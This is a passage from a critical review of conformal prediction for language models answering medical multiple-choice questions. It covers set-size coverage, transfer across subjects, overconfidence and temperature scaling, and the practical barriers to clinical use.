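Kumar and colleagues also state that coverage was consistent across all set sizes, but this is incompatible with their own averages for several subjects. Consistent coverage would be valuable because a clinician could then trust a one-option set as much as a three-option set.

A set with all four options always contains the answer, so when overall coverage is below 100%, the smaller sets must have lower coverage than the overall figure. The share of full sets isn't published, but the average size gives a minimum, because any other set has at most three options. In professional medicine, an average of 3.4 means that at least 40% of the sets were full. Since overall coverage was 91%, at most 85% of the remaining sets contained the answer (51 of 60). In formal logic, at least 70% of the sets were full, and at most about 73% of the rest contained the answer.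 Rounding in the published figures could move these limits by a few points.

All the misses fall in sets that exclude at least one answer, and a clinician can learn something only from those sets. For professional medicine, the error rate among those sets was about 15% or more, compared with the 9% that the table implies. Mehrtens and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their skin images, where overall coverage was almost exactly on target but varied a lot by set size.

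### The comparison with fixed-size sets

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues built fixed-size sets from the model's top one, two, three or four options for every question. Coverage fell sharply as the fixed size shrank. But the coverage of one-option conformal sets stayed close to 90% in most subjects, which the authors take as evidence that conformal prediction does something a simple top-*k* rule can't.

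The two figures are calculated on different groups of questions. The figure for the top-one rule includes every question in the subject, even those the model has little chance of getting right, while the figure for one-option conformal sets includes only the minority on which the model was confident. When a set has one option, that option is the model's top answer, so the two methods have the same accuracy on those questions.

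A fair comparison would use all the questions and hold the average set size equal. The public relations questions would have suited this well, because their conformal sets averaged 3.0 options at the 90% target and contained the correct answer for 93% of the questions. The authors chart the coverage from always listing the model's top three options but don't compare it with the 93%. Conformal sets would probably have somewhat higher coverage, since they list fewer options on easy questions and more on hard ones.

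## How the guarantee holds up on other subjects, newer models and in clinics

Kumar and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by setting the threshold on one exam subject and testing it on another, for every pairing of their 16 subjects. With a threshold from high school computer science, the sets for business ethics contained the right answer only about 83% of the time, against a target of 90%. Thresholds transferred much better among clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology.

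Coverage falls when the calibration questions are easier for the model than the new ones. Suppose that in an easy subject the model assigns the correct option a probability of at least 30% on nine questions out of ten. The method then sets its threshold at 30% and drops every option below it. If the correct option reaches 30% on only seven questions out of ten in a harder subject, coverage there is 70%. A threshold calibrated on the hard subject would give coverage above 90% on the easy one, but with larger sets than necessary.

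Whether the guarantee holds on another subject depends on how much probability the model gives to correct options, and the topic is only a rough guide to that. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) used Llama-2-7B and set a single threshold for the same 16 subjects. Overall coverage was on target, but it was too high for professional medicine and too low for clinical knowledge, two subjects that most people would pool.

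The 83% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging over 100 splits cancels most of the luck within a subject, where both halves come from the same pool of questions, but not between subjects. MMLU has only 100 test questions in each of these two subjects, so chance would typically move the coverage by about 4 points even if the model found both subjects equally hard. Among 240 ordered pairs, several should be 7 points low by chance alone.

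### Correcting for a change of subject

Larger tests leave little doubt that the problem is real. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, sorted about 10,000 MMLU questions into 17 subjects and tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Every model fell well below the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half.

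Their remedy requires a batch of the new questions but not their answers. A program turns each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier then learns to tell calibration questions from new ones, and calibration questions that look more like the new ones get more weight. A question with a weight of 3 counts as three questions when the method calculates the threshold.

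This raised median coverage for all 16 models and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the sets modestly larger. The guarantee is also weaker than the ordinary one. Coverage is at least 90% minus a penalty for how much the scores still differ between the weighted calibration questions and the new ones, and nobody can measure that penalty without the answers to the new questions. If a hospital's cases read like the calibration questions but are harder to diagnose, the weights won't help. The method also needs enough relevant calibration questions. At a 10% error rate, it has to keep every answer option if the weights amount to fewer than nine equally weighted questions.

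Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, changed the score instead. They had five open models answer each question 50 times. Their score combines how often a model gave an answer with how much seeing the question made that answer more likely, as measured from the model's internal layers. They tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with up to ten options per question, and took the threshold from a different discipline each time. The average miss rate was 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for an earlier conformal method, and the average set had 1.80 options instead of 2.17.

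Both numbers improved, which is encouraging. But Wang and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee when the subject changes, and their score requires access to a model's internals.

### Medical questions and newer models

The 2023 experiment used one model, so it couldn't show whether the medical results would hold for others. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, which its developers extended for Arabic. The test used 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. It covered 24 settings, which combined the two models, the two languages, three error rates, and option probabilities with and without a correction. Average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24.

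The table shows how much that coverage was worth. The two columns about sets are for a 90% target and corrected probabilities.

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before correction | Share of options in the average set | Questions with a one-option set | Error on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 39% | 63% | 23% | 10% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 49% | 78% | 5% | 35% |
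| Jais, English | 37% | 24% | 86% | 1% | 45% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 54% |

Random sets would need 90% of the options. Qwen's English sets had about 2.5 options out of four, clearly fewer than random sets would need and also fewer than the 3.2 to 3.4 in LLaMA-13B's medical sets. Jais barely beat random selection. The English and Arabic questions come from different exams, so Mariya doesn't attribute the gap between them to language.

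Both models were far more overconfident than LLaMA-13B, whose expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 1% to 7%. Qwen gave its top answer a probability of more than 99% on 69% of the English questions, but was right on only 66% of those. Some of this difference may arise because Kumar and colleagues averaged ten prompts per question, which lowers confidence, while Mariya used one.

The correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a single fitted number before softmax. For example, dividing scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 by 2 lowers the top option's probability from 64% to 46%. Qwen's English scores needed a divisor of 8.7. Scaling cut the ECE to between 3.5% and 6.8% in the four cases, but Qwen's English sets stayed at 2.51 options on average because the conformal threshold had already adjusted for the overconfidence. Jais wasn't useful even with a low ECE. Its corrected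 confidence was close to chance on most questions, and it chose option C for 60% of the Arabic ones.

After scaling, Qwen's one-option sets were right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic, both below the 90% that a reader might expect. Mariya also tried ordinary selective classification, which uses no prediction sets. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%. The one-option sets covered slightly more of the questions (23%) but had an error rate of about 13%, so they showed no clear advantage over sorting by confidence.

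Coverage was much lower than average in some specialties. With Qwen, it was 81% for English microbiology and 78% for Arabic surgery. Luck may explain part of the microbiology result, which is based on 74 questions and is the lowest of many subjects. Surgery had 128 questions, and chance would typically move its figure by less than 3 points, so a 12-point shortfall is hard to dismiss as luck.

Smaller models produced less useful prediction sets. Ke and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of MedMCQA, MedQA and MMLU. At a 10% error rate, nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset produced sets that always contained all four options. The smallest sets, from Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, averaged 2.43 options, but it's hard to put much weight on this result because the paper reports contradictory error rates elsewhere.

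### Questions with a missing fact

Patients' first accounts often leave out something important. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, studied this with about 2,000 questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed the most important fact, and one with both changes. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and four GPT models, including GPT-4.1, on these versions, with a 90% coverage target.

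Removing the key fact had a fairly small effect on set size. Adding the option to abstain had a much larger effect, and Machcha and colleagues conclude that explicit abstention options make models safer. Part of that increase may be mechanical, since the set has one more option it can include. The small effect of removing the key fact seems more important for medicine, because doctors can't rely on set size to detect a missing crucial finding if it hardly changes when that finding is removed.

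The models also did not make up for this by abstaining. Human annotators looked at 49 of the questions with a missing fact and judged that a clinician would hold off answering 38 of them. The Qwen model abstained on only five of those 38, and also on two questions that the annotators considered answerable. This check was small and covered one family of models, but larger models and step-by-step reasoning also brought little improvement in the main experiment.

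### When the model is almost always right

All these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model changes what a 90% target does. If a model's top answer is right on 95 questions out of 100, listing only that answer already beats the target. Conformal prediction instead sets a probability cut-off that the correct option meets on about 90 questions. For a confident model, the cut-off will probably be above 50%. Two options can't both have more than 50%, so every set would then contain one option or none. The method would leave out about five correct top answers because the user's target allows ten misses.

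The target therefore has to allow fewer errors than the model already makes before the sets can add anything to its top answer. A 99% target would be strict enough for this model, but it needs far more data. With the minimum of 99 calibration questions, the true miss rate has about a 14% chance of being more than double the intended 1%. To control a 1% error rate with the same relative precision that 1,000 questions give for a 10% rate, a hospital would need about 11,000 questions, nearly as many as the 12,723 in the whole English part of MedQA.

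Mistakes in the answer key also start to matter. If 2% of the listed answers are wrong and the model rightly gives them almost no probability, a 99% target raises the threshold until the prediction sets include nearly every option. Mariya had to discard 31 of the 4,959 Arabic questions because the listed answer wasn't an option letter or pointed to an empty option, and that count includes only errors that a program can detect.

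Access to a model's probabilities is another obstacle. Machcha and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company doesn't release theirs. A user could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but a strong model will often give the same answer 20 times out of 20, so the counts don't show which option is second best.

### From the exam to the clinic

Kumar and colleagues proposed that clinics read a prediction set like a differential diagnosis and send uncertain screening results for manual review. Both ideas are reasonable, but the first has an immediate problem. Somebody has to write the list of possible diagnoses, and if the right disease isn't on it, the prediction set can't include that disease at any threshold.

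The model could write the list of options itself. In their tests on open-ended trivia questions, Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question, grouped the ones with the same meaning, and treated the groups as the options. This limits the error rates a user can ask for. If none of the replies is right on 15% of the calibration questions, the method can't achieve a 10% error rate, however it scores the replies. Their trivia results use a 30% error rate, which would be far too high for most diagnoses.

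Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a study in JAMA Network Open that tested 21 models on 29 clinical cases. The models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad differential. This complicates the proposal, because the second and third entries are the reason to have a differential. Conformal prediction can lengthen the list, but it relies on the model's ranking.

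Another reply is to apply the method to free text. Rubashevskii and colleagues build on a version in which a program splits an answer into factual claims, scores each for uncertainty, and deletes those above a threshold. With an 80% target, at least 80% of answers should have no false claims left. They tested this on general topics such as cities and films. With the Mistral 7B model, the filter kept fewer than four claims per answer on average and deleted about 82% of the correct claims along with the false ones.

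The filter's guarantee also differs from coverage, which means that a prediction set usually contains the right answer. The filter guarantees only that false claims are usually left out, so an empty answer satisfies it. A doctor worried about an overlooked disease needs coverage.

A hospital with enough cases could set a separate threshold for each specialty where coverage is weak. Where the groups are unclear, a model can estimate the threshold from the text. Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how high the threshold should be for each prompt, then calibrated the adjusted scores on separate data. With one shared threshold and an 80% target, coverage had been 73% for questions about landmarks and 86% for questions about inventions. The adjustment brought these to 79% and 81%. The formal guarantee still applies only to average coverage, so coverage could be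 low for a rare condition with few similar cases in the data.

Standard conformal prediction also counts every miss equally, whether the disease is meningitis or a cold, so all the misses allowed by a 10% limit could be dangerous diseases. A more general method lets the user assign a loss to each kind of miss and then limits the average loss. A hospital could give a missed meningitis a loss of 1 and a missed cold a loss of 0.01, though clinicians would have to agree on these weights. Under the rule that Ke and colleagues use, with *n* calibration cases and a limit of α, the average loss on those cases must be no more than (α(*n* + 1) − 1)/*n*. For 999 cases and a limit of 1%, that is 0.9%. Ke and colleagues gave every miss a loss of 1, which reduces the rule to ordinary conformal prediction, so they didn't test the weighted version.

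Manual review is the more practical of the two proposals, because it doesn't require a doctor to interpret a set. Its drawback is the workload. Going by the results for Qwen in English, keeping errors to about 10% of the answers shown would mean sending four out of five cases to a person. A stronger model would send fewer, but a review system based on confidence could still fail to flag cases with a missing fact.

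For those cases, asking a question may be better than abstaining. Maximin Lange and colleagues published a framework in March 2026 that pushes models to seek context before giving advice. With the framework, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question 97% of the time, up from under 8%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Lange's group has tested it only on written cases.

The most direct way to address all the problems of transfer is local recalibration, in which a hospital collects its own past cases, checks the diagnoses, and sets the threshold on those cases. This replaces exam questions with real patients, and a clinical guarantee probably couldn't mean much without it. But doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients they decide to test further, so the cases with reliable answers may not be exchangeable with those of all the patients who come in. The threshold is also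 specific to one model and one prompt, so the hospital would have to recalibrate whenever the supplier updated the model.

Even a well-calibrated prediction set might not improve anyone's decisions. Kumar and colleagues measured coverage on exam questions, as did Mariya, and neither study involved clinicians. A randomized trial could settle this fairly cheaply. Managed Healthcare Executive describes one in which researchers in Pakistan gave 58 physicians six written cases. Those who could use a language model averaged 71% on a diagnostic reasoning score, against 43% for those with only conventional resources. The same design would work with one group seeing the model's single answer and another seeing its prediction set.
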